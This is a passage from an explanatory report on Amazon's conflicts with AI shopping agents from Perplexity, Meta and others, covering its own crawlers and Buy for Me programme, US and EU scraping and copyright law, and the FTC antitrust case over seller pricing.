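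On the same day, another user described sending Grok Bot a photograph of his credit card, which it then used to book him a flight. His account gives some support to Amazon's view that customers are handing sensitive details to agents rather casually. Musk promised that SpaceX would cover all losses if the agent bought the wrong thing or leaked card details. But if a stolen card led to fraudulent orders on Amazon, Amazon would have to deal with the complaints whether or not SpaceX eventually paid.

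### Google's and OpenAI's agents

TechSpot reported in a September headline that Amazon "plans to block Google and OpenAI's too". The article's only support for this is an unsourced statement that Amazon is "actively working to block" their agents. 财联社 claims that Amazon has sued over both companies' assistants, but this is probably wrong, since other coverage of Amazon's dispute with agents mentions only the suit against Perplexity. The 财联社 article also says that Spotify opened all its online shops to AI agents, apparently confusing it with Shopify.

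There is better evidence that Amazon had been keeping out both Google and OpenAI since 2025. This evidence includes the robots.txt rules and two TechRadar articles. *I tried to get ChatGPT Agent (and Gemini) to shop on Amazon* reports that neither agent could be made to shop there, and *Amazon blocks ChatGPT's new shopping agent* describes how Amazon shut out ChatGPT's shopping research feature in the week OpenAI launched it. TechSpot may have presented these older measures as a plan. They don't show that Amazon has decided on a new block like the one on Muse, with a popup for customers who send Google's or OpenAI's agent to their accounts.

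### May a customer send an agent in her place?

These disputes are about whether a customer can let software use her Amazon account when Amazon has refused permission to the software's maker. Nobody involved denies that she can use the account herself.

The argument for letting customers use the Assistant is that they are still the ones shopping. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued to the Ninth Circuit that users, not Perplexity, operate the Assistant, and later called the ruling correct both legally and technically. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* also opposed Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. People already use software to fill in forms, compare prices and translate pages, and it would be odd if each shop could choose which of these tools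 its customers may run on their own computers. On the public interest, Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology."

Amazon argues that when a customer shops through an agent, a second company becomes involved. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared Muse to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants, and to online travel agencies, which sell airlines' tickets. She said such businesses should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate".

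Her comparison fits some agents better than others. Muse resembles a delivery app fairly closely, because Meta runs it on its own machines, stores customers' logins and has signed up other retailers as partners. Comet's Assistant is more like a helper who sits beside customers and tells them where to click. But Perplexity receives screenshots of the pages they open, and Amazon has objected in court to the transfer of sensitive data (Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026)). Customers can agree to share their order history, but they may not realise how much of it appears in a screenshot.

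Goldman sees serious problems on either side. If websites can ban tools through their terms, people may break a contract by accident when they visit a page without checking its terms. But Amazon had made its wishes very clear to Perplexity, and he asks why the law shouldn't enforce them. Site owners need some power to turn visitors away, if only to stop attacks, and he expects them to claim more than they need. He also notes that the August ruling leaves customers exposed, because if they are the ones who access Amazon, Amazon could sue them.

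### Security or advertising?

Perplexity said in its appeal brief that the ban exists because Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with ads, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026). Amazon disputed this in court and said it was worried about a "degraded shopping experience", according to FindLaw.

Both motives are plausible, and Amazon could have both. Its security argument is strongest for agents that log in, because they can see private data and spend money. Its advertising argument also has some merit. According to Amazon's complaint, quoted by RetailWire, advertisers pay only for "legitimate human impressions", so Amazon has to detect agents and exclude their visits from the bill. Undisclosed agents make that harder and may cost advertisers money.

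But security can't explain the rules against OpenAI's crawlers, ChatGPT-User and OAI-SearchBot, because they read public pages and don't need anyone's password or card. Amazon might want to limit the load on its servers or stop competitors from monitoring its prices, but these are business reasons too. The most likely motive is that Amazon "doesn’t want to just be the back end of the internet", as Scot Wingo, who runs a company that prepares retailers for AI shopping, told Digiday. Amazon's advertising business depends on people browsing its own site, so it has a lot to lose if shoppers read about its products elsewhere.

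When Modern Retail checked in 2025, Walmart and eBay had not added rules like Amazon's for AI crawlers. Modern Retail (2025) also reports that Walmart, Target and Etsy had signed partnerships with ChatGPT. Walmart and Best Buy are partners for Muse, the agent that Amazon considers unsafe. They may have agreed on a safer connection that doesn't involve customers' passwords, so their partnerships don't prove that Amazon is wrong about the risk. But they do suggest that a retailer worried about security can ask for better arrangements instead of asking Meta to leave, as Amazon did.

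### Would an agent that identified itself get in?

Amazon probably would not admit an AI agent just because it identified itself, although Amazon often complains that agents hide their identity. Its robots.txt rules work by name, so they affect only software that identifies itself. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products would not be welcome, and it asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse altogether. It did not offer to admit either company's agent in return for a label.

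A label would still be useful to Amazon's advertisers and to anyone investigating a fraudulent order. But Perplexity and Meta have little reason to provide one, because Amazon could use it to block their agents more reliably.

Hendrickson's statement makes clear that Amazon wants the right to decide which shopping agents to admit. Jassy expects to work with general shopping agents eventually, so he may be willing to admit some under a negotiated deal. Amazon has not announced terms. It might ask an agent to show Amazon's sponsored listings, share what the customer was looking for or pay a commission, and any of these would recover part of what Amazon loses when an agent does the browsing. Until there is a deal, a company that labels its agent as one will mostly make it easier for Amazon to block.

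## May Amazon crawl rival shops while it shuts out other companies' agents?

In the United States, Amazon can probably collect prices, measurements and other facts from shops' public pages, even if the shops object. It has much less freedom to republish their photographs and descriptions, and in Europe a large catalogue may have extra legal protection. No general rule requires a company that crawls other websites to open its own. The complaint that Amazon is inconsistent is therefore mainly about fairness, although some of Amazon's arguments in court could be used against it.

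Reuters could not determine how Amazon would crawl other retailers' sites or whether it would always need permission, according to The Jerusalem Post. The best clues are the crawlers Amazon already runs and how it gathered listings for Shop Direct.

### Amazon's existing crawlers

Amazon describes three crawlers on a page for website owners, last updated on October 26, 2026. OpenAI has a close counterpart to each, and Amazon disallows all three OpenAI crawlers in its own robots.txt file.

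| Purpose | Amazon's crawler | OpenAI's counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting material that may train AI models | Amazonbot | GPTBot |
| Finding pages to show in search | Amzn-SearchBot | OAI-SearchBot |
| Fetching a live page to answer someone's question | Amzn-User | ChatGPT-User |

A shop can refuse these crawlers by naming them in its robots.txt file and listing the pages they may not fetch. Amazon says its systems take about 24 hours to detect a change. The shop can also put a "noindex" tag on a single page.

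Some of Amazon's crawling rules work in its favour. If a shop's robots.txt file doesn't mention Amzn-SearchBot but allows other search crawlers, Amazon follows the rules for those. A shop that let Google in years ago has therefore let Amazon in too, unless it adds a rule for Amzn-SearchBot. Amzn-User "may not follow all robots.txt directives", because a person's question can trigger it. If Amazon can't fetch the file, it proceeds as if the shop had none.

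Amazon doesn't mention Shop Direct, Buy for Me or World Product Graph on this page, so a merchant can't tell from it whether blocking all three crawlers would keep her products out of Amazon's search results. Amazon offers some independent content creators rewards for letting Amazonbot crawl their pages, including an extra 1% commission on eligible sales they refer.

### Public pages and passwords

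The US has no single law on web scraping, as the law firm ZwillGen's *How Artificial Intelligence is Shaping Web Scraping Litigation* (2026) explains. A shop that wanted to stop Amazon would have to choose among several state and federal claims, most of which predate AI shopping.

The most serious claim is unauthorized access under the CFAA, the federal hacking law. The leading case on scraping public pages is *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. hiQ used bots to collect public LinkedIn profiles and sold analyses of employees. According to IP Update, LinkedIn demanded in 2017 that hiQ stop, citing the CFAA among other laws, and hiQ immediately sued. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ in 2019 and again in 2022.

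Between those two rulings, the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States*, in which it described access to a computer as a matter of whether a gate is up or down. A page that anyone can open has no gate, so on that reasoning LinkedIn's letter didn't make hiQ's visits hacking, and a letter from a rival shop probably wouldn't make Amazon's visits hacking either. But the appeals court was only deciding whether hiQ deserved temporary protection, and it found "serious questions" in hiQ's favour without settling the law. Troutman, another law firm, describes the opinion as a strong indication of the appeals court's view.

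Amazon's recent loss to Perplexity adds little to this protection. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity because the customer's own browser contacted Amazon, a point that The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* also stresses. Amazon runs its own crawlers, so it would have trouble claiming that someone else was visiting the shop and has to rely on the pages being public.

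A shop would therefore have a much better hacking claim if Amazon's software got past a login meant to keep strangers out. It would still have to prove the $5,000 loss that the law requires, which is a lot for a small business. Proving that loss may be getting easier in some places. McCarthy's *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA ‘Loss’ Beyond Technological Harm* covers *Moxie v. Nielsen*, in which the appeals court for Utah, Colorado and four other states took a wider view of which losses count.

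### Terms of use

Amazon's conditions of use prohibit visitors from collecting product listings, descriptions or prices, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Any rival shop could adopt the same clause. If the clause bound everyone who loaded a page, Amazon could not lawfully crawl the shops that used it.

In *Meta v. Bright Data*, a federal judge in California ruled in January 2024 that Meta's terms didn't prohibit Bright Data, a company that collects and sells web data, from collecting public pages while logged out. Bright Data had Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta had no evidence that it had used them to collect data from behind a login. The website Signal Census points out that this protection ends when a scraper logs in. hiQ, by contrast, eventually lost to LinkedIn over a user agreement it had accepted.

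Amazon would therefore be safest if its crawlers never opened accounts at other shops. Even then, a shop could improve its chance of enforcing its terms by writing to Amazon and stating them clearly. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), an appeals court in New York held a company to terms it had seen repeatedly while collecting data, although it had never clicked to accept them.

Copyright law may also override a shop's terms. In May 2024, another California judge dismissed scraping claims that X Corp., the owner of the social network X, had brought against Bright Data. He reasoned that X was trying to create a "private copyright system" over posts that its users owned. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) explains that X had only a non-exclusive licence to those posts. Davis Polk's *Recent District Court decision casts doubt on terms of use* warns that the same logic threatens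 any clause restricting the use of data a company doesn't own.

Other courts may disagree, so a shop's chances may depend on where it sues. *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For* contrasts a 2022 appeals ruling against the lyrics site Genius, which had sued Google for copying its transcriptions, with the older *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, where a different appeals court took the opposite approach.

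If Amazon's contract claim against Perplexity led to a broad ruling that a website's terms bind companies that never accepted them, rival shops could cite that ruling against Amazon's crawlers.

### Server load and technical barriers

A shop can also complain that a crawler interferes with its computers. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), the defendant ran a site for searching many auction sites at once, much as Amazon would like shoppers to search many shops. Its software sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day, at most about 1.5% of the total eBay received. The judge ordered Bidder's Edge to stop, partly because many others doing the same might harm eBay's system.

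This claim has since weakened. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's highest court required actual or threatened harm to the computer system, so unwanted messages alone were not enough. A crawler that fetched each page of a 4,000-product shop once a day would make one request about every 22 seconds, which would hardly affect an ordinary web server. A shop would have a better case if Amazon's software sent requests in heavy bursts. The shop can't prevent these bursts with a crawl-delay rule, a line in robots.txt that specifies how long crawlers should wait between pages, because Amazon's crawlers don't support it.

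Ignoring robots.txt is probably not illegal in itself in the US. US copyright law bans breaking technical measures that control access to protected works, but a federal judge, Sidney Stein, has held that robots.txt isn't such a measure, according to a survey of 2026 cases by the website Actually Useful Extensions. The file contains requests for crawlers to stay away but doesn't physically stop them. Software that defeats an active anti-bot system could be treated differently. McCarthy describes a series of recent lawsuits that use this ban to reopen the questions in *hiQ*, and sees *Cordova v. Huneault*, a recent California ruling, as another sign that such claims are displacing ordinary copyright law for public content. If he is right, a technical barrier might protect a shop better than its terms.

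### Copyright

A company that sues for copyright infringement must show that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original parts of the work, according to Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026). The Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that facts aren't original. A publisher had copied more than a thousand entries from a telephone company's alphabetical directory of names and numbers, and the court ruled that the work of compiling a list doesn't by itself create a copyright. An original selection or arrangement of facts can be copyrighted, but the copyright doesn't cover the facts themselves.

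A crawler usually copies the whole page before any software extracts the facts, so Amazon would briefly hold the photographs and text too. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray note that collecting data for AI systems, including those that look up material to answer questions, generally involves making copies in the legal sense. Amazon would probably argue fair use, which allows some unlicensed copying. A helpful precedent is *Ticketmaster v. Tickets.com* (2003), in which a California court accepted temporarily copying pages to extract event details.

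Displaying the copied material is riskier. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon*, a 2007 case against Amazon and Google over photographs in search results, the Ninth Circuit found that Google's small preview images were probably fair use because they helped people find things. Amazon could make the same argument for a thumbnail that links to the other shop. The argument would be weaker for a full-size photograph on an Amazon page with a "Buy for Me" button, because the picture would serve the same purpose there as on the merchant's own site.

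### The European database right

The European Union protects some databases even when their contents are plain facts. Under a 1996 directive, a company that has invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting data can stop others from taking all or a substantial part of it. Repeatedly and systematically taking small parts can also infringe the right, so a crawler can't always avoid infringement by collecting a few products a day. The right lasts for 15 years and generally covers only database makers based in Europe.

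The EU's highest court has narrowed the database right. In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), it ruled that money spent creating data doesn't count towards the investment needed for protection. A shop that sets its own prices is creating that data, so its price list may not qualify. A retailer that has gathered and checked specifications from five hundred manufacturers has a much better claim. In *CV-Online Latvia v. Melons* (2021), a dispute over a search engine for job advertisements, the court also required harm to the owner's ability to recover its investment. Amazon might not cause that harm if it sent shoppers to the retailer's site, but it probably would if it used the retailer's research to keep them on Amazon.

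The EU also allows companies to copy material for automated analysis if they have lawful access to it, unless the owner has opted out. For online material, the opt-out must be machine-readable. A robots.txt rule may well be enough, so the file could have more legal force in Europe than in the US. Amazon hasn't had to face this with Shop Direct, which Schock reports is available only to US customers, with no launch date for Germany, but a catalogue of the world's products would need to include European shops.

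### One product page

Suppose Shop A, from the invented example, sells the Dunmere Swift 4 Pet vacuum cleaner. The product page is public and shows a price, specifications, a description, three photographs and forty customer reviews. Amazon crawls the page without logging in. The table gives the likely result for each part, though a court could disagree on any of them.

| Part of the page | United States | European Union |
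|---|---|---|
| Price | Amazon can probably take it | Probably the same, even for many prices, if Shop A sets them itself |
| Specification table | It can take the values, but not an original layout | It can take a few values, but copying most of Shop A's collection could infringe the database right |
| Written description | It can take the facts, but not the wording | Much the same |
| Photographs | It probably can't display them without permission, except perhaps as small previews | It usually needs permission |
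| Customer reviews | It can take the average score and facts the reviews mention, but not their full text | Similar, with privacy rules for reviewers' names and other personal data |

Shop A may not own everything on the page. If Dunmere wrote the description and took the photographs, Dunmere would be the one to sue, and it might already have licensed them to Amazon through a product feed. Customers normally own their reviews and license them to the shop, as X's users do with their posts. If Shop A tried to use its terms to stop Amazon copying the reviews, it would be in X's position.

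For World Product Graph, Amazon mainly needs facts, such as which filter fits the Swift 4 Pet, and facts are the easiest part of a page to take lawfully. Amazon has already taken on the harder legal problem with its existing Shop Direct feature, which needs attractive listings with a picture and some text.

### Merchants who found their products on Amazon

Amazon didn't always ask merchants before listing them in Shop Direct and Buy for Me. The fullest account is Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026), based on interviews with five small merchants who objected.

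Angie Chua runs Bobo Design Studio, a stationery brand in California, and had avoided selling on Amazon since she founded it in 2016. In late December 2025 she noticed orders from email addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon". Several were for out-of-stock or discontinued products, so she had to cancel orders and issue refunds. Amazon's listing for one of her vinyl stickers showed a pair of pants, which she has never sold. Even after Amazon told her it had removed her products, she found incomplete listings with jumbled titles made from her keywords, and worried that they would draw searches away from her site.

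Amanda Stewart, who owns the children's clothing brand Mochi Kids in Salt Lake City, found about 4,000 of her products on Amazon. She had received around 16 orders through Buy for Me since November. One of her suppliers, which bars shops from selling its goods on Amazon, contacted her when it saw them there, and she had to explain that she hadn't listed them. Emi Moon, a digital artist, found her entire catalogue on the site, including gift cards. Hitchcock Paper, a stationery business in Virginia, received dozens of orders for a stress ball it doesn't sell (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

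Sammy Gorin's case is the most worrying legally. Gorin, an artist in New York, sells to retailers through a password-protected section of her website. Retailers must submit tax certificates to use it because wholesale orders are exempt from sales tax. Gorin bought a product from that section through Buy for Me, although she had never joined the programme. If ordinary shoppers could do the same, she might owe tax on their orders, and her customers would see the wholesale prices she keeps hidden.

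If Amazon's software got past her password, Gorin's complaint would be much stronger than one about a public page. But the password may have hidden only the wholesale section, while her shop's software still published the products somewhere else without one. This can happen when a shop adds a login to an ordinary catalogue. Modern Retail doesn't explain how Amazon obtained the product.

Chua set up a survey for other merchants, and 145 brands responded that they believed Amazon had listed them without consent. By March 2026, Shop Direct included more than 400,000 merchants. The survey may undercount those who objected, because people heard of it mainly through social media and many merchants may never have noticed that they were on Amazon. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many joined by choice.

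Some merchants also liked the extra sales. Sarah Burzio, the stationery seller whose listings Amazon had duplicated, told Bloomberg that she hadn't worried at first because "We were getting customers." Amazon said that both programmes were tests that help small businesses find new customers, and that it had received positive feedback on them. It said it regularly refreshes the details it copies from merchants' sites and may modify them for display. It denied generating AI images of brands' products, which leaves the pants unexplained. It also said it promptly removed merchants who opted out by email.

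Moon and other merchants wanted Amazon to ask their permission first. The other merchants told Modern Retail (2026) in March that it had not. By then, an intellectual property lawyer had contacted Chua about possible legal action, according to Value Added Resource's *Amazon's “Buy For Me” Agentic AI Sparks Backlash*. Any such case would probably be more about photographs, text and misleading listings than about collecting prices.

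Amazon announced product feeds for Shop Direct that same month, and PPC Land's *Amazon opens Shop Direct to third party feeds* presents them as a formal system of consent. A merchant who sends a feed has agreed to take part. But feeds didn't replace the older method for everyone. In the same announcement, Amazon directed merchants to a page about opting out, which suggests that some were still in Shop Direct without having joined.

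### Is Amazon being inconsistent?

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 for sending an agent to its site without permission. A few weeks later, small merchants discovered that Amazon's agent had been placing orders on their sites. The e-commerce analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas pointed out the contradiction on LinkedIn. According to *Amazon's AI Hypocrisy* in IBTimes UK, retailers see Amazon doing what it accuses others of, "only on a far larger scale".

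Amazon's best reply is that reading a public page is different from acting inside a customer's account. Someone who reads a public page learns only what the shop shows everyone, while an agent in a customer's account can see private data and spend her money. Courts make a similar distinction between public pages and those behind a login. On this view, Amazon can crawl a rival's catalogue and still object to Perplexity's Comet browser or Meta's Muse.

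The distinction is sound, but Amazon doesn't follow it. It also refuses OpenAI's crawlers, which only read public pages. If it is harmless for Amazon to read prices at another shop, it should be harmless for OpenAI to read them at Amazon.

Amazon's Buy for Me also raises a problem, because it places orders on other shops' sites, which goes well beyond reading them. Unlike with Comet and Muse, the customer asks Amazon to place the order and gives it her details for that purpose. Amazon doesn't appear to need her account at the other shop, so the risk to her private data there is smaller. But if Amazon's listing is wrong, the merchant has to cancel the order and deal with the customer, as Chua did.

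Amazon also argued in court that a customer's permission to use an agent doesn't replace the website's permission. By that standard, a shopper who taps "Buy for Me" can't consent for Bobo Design Studio. Amazon could reply that Perplexity carried on after a clear refusal, whereas Amazon says it removes merchants who object. That difference matters, but it doesn't help merchants who don't know Amazon has included them.

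If a merchant sued over Buy for Me, Amazon might have to rely on Perplexity's argument that the customer is the one using the site. The argument would be weaker for Amazon, because the shopper never opens the merchant's page and, judging by Amazon's description, the company's own systems place the order. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) concludes from the Perplexity ruling that such technical details may matter significantly. The merchant would still struggle to prove hacking, because an ordinary checkout is open to anyone.

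Contract claims might work better, since a buyer often has to accept a shop's terms before paying. There is also a precedent for suing the company that supplies the buying software. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. He suggests Amazon might use similar theories against Perplexity. A merchant whose terms banned automated buying could try the same theories against Amazon.

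Amazon would be more consistent if it held that each website decides which software to admit, a position it has come close to in its disputes with Perplexity and Meta. It could then refuse OpenAI's crawlers for any reason, as long as it accepted refusals from other shops just as readily. Its two main crawlers mostly meet that standard, because a shop can turn them away by adding a line to its robots.txt file.

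Amzn-User doesn't fully meet it, and Amazon's handling of Shop Direct fell further short. Chua had decided years earlier not to sell on Amazon, but she had to find the listings and send an email before Amazon acted on that decision. Some of the brands in Chua's survey use Shopify, which had added a default policy to its merchants' sites to discourage unauthorized scraping. It isn't clear whether Amazon's software ignored that policy or did something the policy didn't cover.

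Amazon can also keep out unwanted agents far better than a small shop can. It has engineers to detect them and lawyers who can spend years in court. Chelsea Ward, another stationery seller, told Modern Retail, "Amazon knows we have such little room to punch back". To crawl for World Product Graph without repeating the dispute, Amazon could publish the crawler's name, obey robots.txt without exceptions, and ask merchants before it places orders on their sites.

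## What would the graph change for rival shops, sellers and AI agents?

If Amazon built the graph, the effect on rival shops would depend mostly on how Amazon chose to rank their products. Claims about who would gain or lose go beyond the aims in the reported document. Some are inferences by Reuters and analysts, and others are inferred from how Amazon treats shops and sellers today.

### A referral or a substitute

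Suppose a shopper asks Alexa for Shopping about the Swift 4 Pet, the invented vacuum cleaner, which Shop A sells for $180 and Amazon doesn't stock. With the graph, the assistant could answer all her questions about it, then link to Shop A or suggest a similar machine sold on Amazon. The link would be free advertising for Shop A, but if Amazon suggested the other machine, it would be using Shop A's product to sell something else.

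Amazon's stated aim favours rival shops. Amazon wrote in its Shop Direct announcement that when a customer asks for a specific brand or product, "we can help them find it and buy it", even if only another store has it. But someone who asks for the best vacuum cleaner for dog hair hasn't named a product, so Amazon has much more freedom to choose one. Famous brands would therefore probably gain more from referrals than small shops that few people know to ask for.

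Ranking software typically gives each product a score and shows the highest-scoring products first. The score can combine the chance that the shopper will buy with the amount the company would earn. The figures below are invented.

| | Swift 4 Pet at Shop A | Similar $180 machine on Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the shopper buys it | 10% | 6% |
| Amazon's income from a sale | $0 | $27 |
| Average income per shopper | $0 | $1.62 |

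Amazon would put the Swift first if it ranked by the chance of a purchase, but the substitute first if it ranked by income, because it doesn't currently charge commission on Shop Direct sales. Charging Shop A a commission of more than 9%, or $16.20, would put the Swift first in the income ranking too, so Shop A might get more visitors. Amazon could also accept less income now to keep shoppers coming back. Outsiders would find it hard to tell from the results alone which rule it used.

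Amazon already makes a similar choice when several sellers offer the same product. It selects one offer, called the Featured Offer (formerly the Buy Box), for the main purchase buttons. Amazon considers price, shipping speed and accuracy, reviews and stock, according to Connected Commerce Council's *Amazon Asks Judge to Dismiss Bogus FTC Lawsuit*, an article that sides with Amazon. If Amazon judged outside shops the same way, many would lose on delivery, and Amazon would have few records of how reliably they ship. Applying the same rule to everyone could therefore still favour goods in Amazon's own warehouses.

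Rival shops might also have to pay to be seen. Amazon auctions advertising space in its search results, so a rival shop that bought these ads would be bidding in an auction run by its competitor. In a lawsuit over these auctions, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 22 states accuse Amazon of secretly overcharging advertisers by more than $20 billion, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*. They have since alleged that it raised ad prices by as much as 250%, according to Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%*. Amazon says the suit misunderstands how advertisers adjust their bids, according to HomePage News.

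Amazon would have less freedom in Europe. The EU's Digital Markets Act bars it from favouring its own products over similar ones from other companies in ranking and in the related crawling and indexing. It is less clear whether Amazon could favour its marketplace sellers, who pay it fees, over outside shops, which don't. Google's experience suggests that Amazon could be penalised for favouring itself. In 2024 the EU's highest court upheld a €2.4 billion fine on Google for giving its own shopping comparison service better placement than its rivals'.

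### What wider price data could mean for sellers

Amazon's marketplace sellers have a different worry, because many also sell elsewhere. The FTC alleges that Amazon monitors prices on other sites and penalizes sellers who charge less there. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reports that the FTC's October 2026 motion describes two methods. Until 2019, Amazon's contracts expressly banned sellers from offering lower prices off Amazon. Since 2015, a mechanism called SC-FOD has disqualified a seller's offer from the Buy Box if Amazon finds a lower price elsewhere.

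An invented example shows why this could raise prices. A seller charges $40 for a kettle on Amazon, pays $14 in fees and keeps $26. On her own website she charges $34, pays $6 in costs and keeps $28, so she earns more even though her customers pay less. Then Amazon finds the lower price and removes her offer from the Buy Box. She can cut her Amazon price to $34, which leaves her about $20, or raise her website price to $40. If most of her sales are on Amazon, she will probably raise the website price.

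The same pressure can hurt rival marketplaces. A marketplace with lower fees could normally attract shoppers because its sellers could charge less. But if those sellers are afraid to undercut their own Amazon prices, the lower fees won't bring in shoppers. When it announced the case, the FTC described this pressure as deterring other online retailers as well as punishing sellers. The agency and the states put the cost to American consumers at more than $11 billion a year.

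World Product Graph could make such monitoring much more thorough, although the passages Reuters quotes don't mention using it this way. Amazon can penalize a lower price only if it finds the price and recognizes the product. With a database that covered small shops and brands' own websites, Amazon would find many more discounts. The software would also make mistakes. If it matched a seller's box of two filters to a single filter at another shop, the seller would appear to charge about twice as much and might unfairly lose the Buy Box.

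Sellers may give Amazon some of this information themselves. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon will let sellers manage Walmart, eBay, Shopify and TikTok sales* that sellers will be able to run their sales on these sites from their Amazon dashboards. This would presumably show Amazon their prices there, but Amazon wouldn't necessarily use those prices to police sellers.

Wider price data could also help sellers. Amazon's Seller Assistant, an AI tool, can already adjust prices continuously within limits the seller chooses, according to *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant* (Westmoreland, 2026). With the graph, it could warn sellers when a shop they had never heard of was undercutting them. But if thousands of sellers let the same software set their prices from the same data, they might have less reason to undercut one another.

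### Amazon's defence and the state of the case

Amazon argues that it promotes good prices by featuring only competitively priced offers and matching other retailers' low prices, and says on its website that the FTC "has it backwards" (Amazon's response to the lawsuit). It says it would have to stop many of the things it does to highlight low prices if the FTC won. In a 2023 motion to dismiss the case, quoted by Publishers Weekly (2023), Amazon's lawyers wrote that matching a rival's discount "is discounting, and the antitrust laws affirmatively encourage it". They also said the complaint didn't name a single product whose price had risen because of Amazon's conduct.

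The argument about matching is convincing when Amazon cuts its own price, but less so for the Buy Box, because a seller can regain her place by raising her price elsewhere. Still, Amazon has a fair point that a shop shouldn't have to promote an offer it knows to be a bad deal. Much therefore depends on what sellers do when they lose the Buy Box. Amazon's lawyers dismissed the evidence that sellers raise prices elsewhere as anecdotes about "a handful of sellers".

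Judge John Chun let most of the case go ahead in 2024 and will decide it himself, without a jury. The two sides answered each other's last major pretrial motions on November 25, 2026, and their replies are due on December 23, Rhodes reports. The trial in Seattle is set for March 29, 2027, but that date could slip. The parties disagree about whether to keep it now that a California judge has called the January start of a related trial unrealistic, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*. No court has ruled in the FTC's case on whether Amazon broke the law.

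California's claims are especially relevant to brands that might contribute data. The state's attorney general alleges that Amazon used major brands such as Levi Strauss to impose higher prices on Walmart, Target and others. If that is true, a database with every shop's current prices would show Amazon which brands to contact. But a judge refused to order Amazon to stop because the state hadn't shown that the conduct was continuing, Law360's *Amazon Beats Calif. AG's 'Ill-Conceived' Injunction Bid* reports.

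Shoppers have had more success at an early stage of their own case. They say Amazon's pricing policies made them pay more on Walmart's and eBay's marketplaces, and a federal judge in Seattle has let some of them sue as a group (Law360's *Consumers Win Partial Class Cert. In Amazon Antitrust Suit*). The ruling is about who can sue together, so it is weak evidence of who will win.

In February 2026 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, banned Amazon from controlling marketplace sellers' prices except in special cases, such as excessive pricing. Amazon had been using software to hide or remove offers whose prices it considered too high. The authority also ordered Amazon to give up about €59 million that it had gained from the practice, and Amazon said it would appeal. The Digital Markets Act also bars Amazon from preventing sellers from charging less on other sites. In Europe,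 then, Amazon might be able to collect some prices that it could not act on without legal risk.

### Would outside agents use Amazon's index?

According to Slashdot's summary of the Reuters report, the plan is partly meant to keep shoppers and AI agents from turning to Google, Reddit or other sources. But Amazon blocks many of those agents, which would keep them from consulting the graph.

Amazon could charge for each lookup in the graph, which would bring in some money even when the shopper bought elsewhere, but the fees alone would probably be too small to justify opening it to others. OpenAI's programs help answer about 50 million shopping queries a day. The same number of lookups would bring in about $18 million a year at a tenth of a cent each, or about $183 million at one cent, which is less than 0.25% of Amazon's annual advertising revenue.

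Amazon could also offer a data interface without a checkout, perhaps using the Universal Commerce Protocol. An agent could look up which filter fits the Swift 4 Pet and get the DF-210 and a link, but couldn't log in or place an order. This would remove the risk to customers' passwords and cards, which is Amazon's best argument against Muse, but it wouldn't protect Amazon's advertising. Amazon could limit the damage by returning only its own offers, although agents would then have good reason to use Google instead.

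Agreements with chosen partners seem the most likely solution. Jassy expects to work with general shopping agents, and private agreements would let Amazon set terms for each one. Amazon made a similar arrangement for sellers on September 23, 2026, three days after it blocked Muse. *Amazon opens its seller tools to outside AI agents* (Bishop, 2026) describes a new plugin that lets sellers run their Amazon businesses from Amazon's own Quick assistant or from Anthropic's Claude. The Claude version is still in beta. Anthropic was an easy first partner because Amazon is a major investor in it.

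The plugin shows that Amazon will let an outside AI company's software use some of its data through a connection that Amazon controls. But the plugin is for sellers, who pay Amazon fees whichever assistant they use. Letting Claude shop for customers would put Amazon's advertising revenue at risk, so the plugin is only weak evidence that Amazon would allow it.

Amazon's cloud business now offers other retailers a version of Amazon's AI shopping technology, the AWS Agentic Shopping Assistant, and says they keep control of their customer data, catalogues and business rules, according to GeekWire. Amazon could also sell access to the graph this way. To use it, retailers would have to trust a competitor, and some have alternatives. Walmart, for example, has put its own assistant, Sparky, into ChatGPT and Gemini.

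Amazon may not need to hurry, as AI agents placed only about one in 6,150 orders on Black Friday. The consultancy Accenture estimates that more than 30% of online commerce, or about $3.1 trillion, could run through agents by 2030, GeekWire reports. If Accenture meant orders that agents place, their share would have to grow more than 1,800-fold in about four years. The forecast is much more plausible if it also counts people who use an agent to choose a product and then buy it themselves. In that case, Amazon would have more to gain from supplying the facts that inform the choice than from processing agents' orders.

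### Would shoppers stay?

The case that the graph would keep people on Amazon is mostly about convenience. Someone who finds the right filter there can order it immediately. Constantin reports that Amazon's assistant can also change delivery instructions, answer questions about refunds and pause recurring deliveries. This gives customers a growing number of reasons to open it. Many don't look for alternatives anyway. Shendruk (2026), in *Part 1*, cites one survey in which 95% of customers were satisfied with Amazon's search results and another in which almost half of Prime members didn't compare prices because they believed Amazon's were the lowest. Both surveys predate 2020, but Amazon tied for first among online retailers in a 2026 customer satisfaction index.

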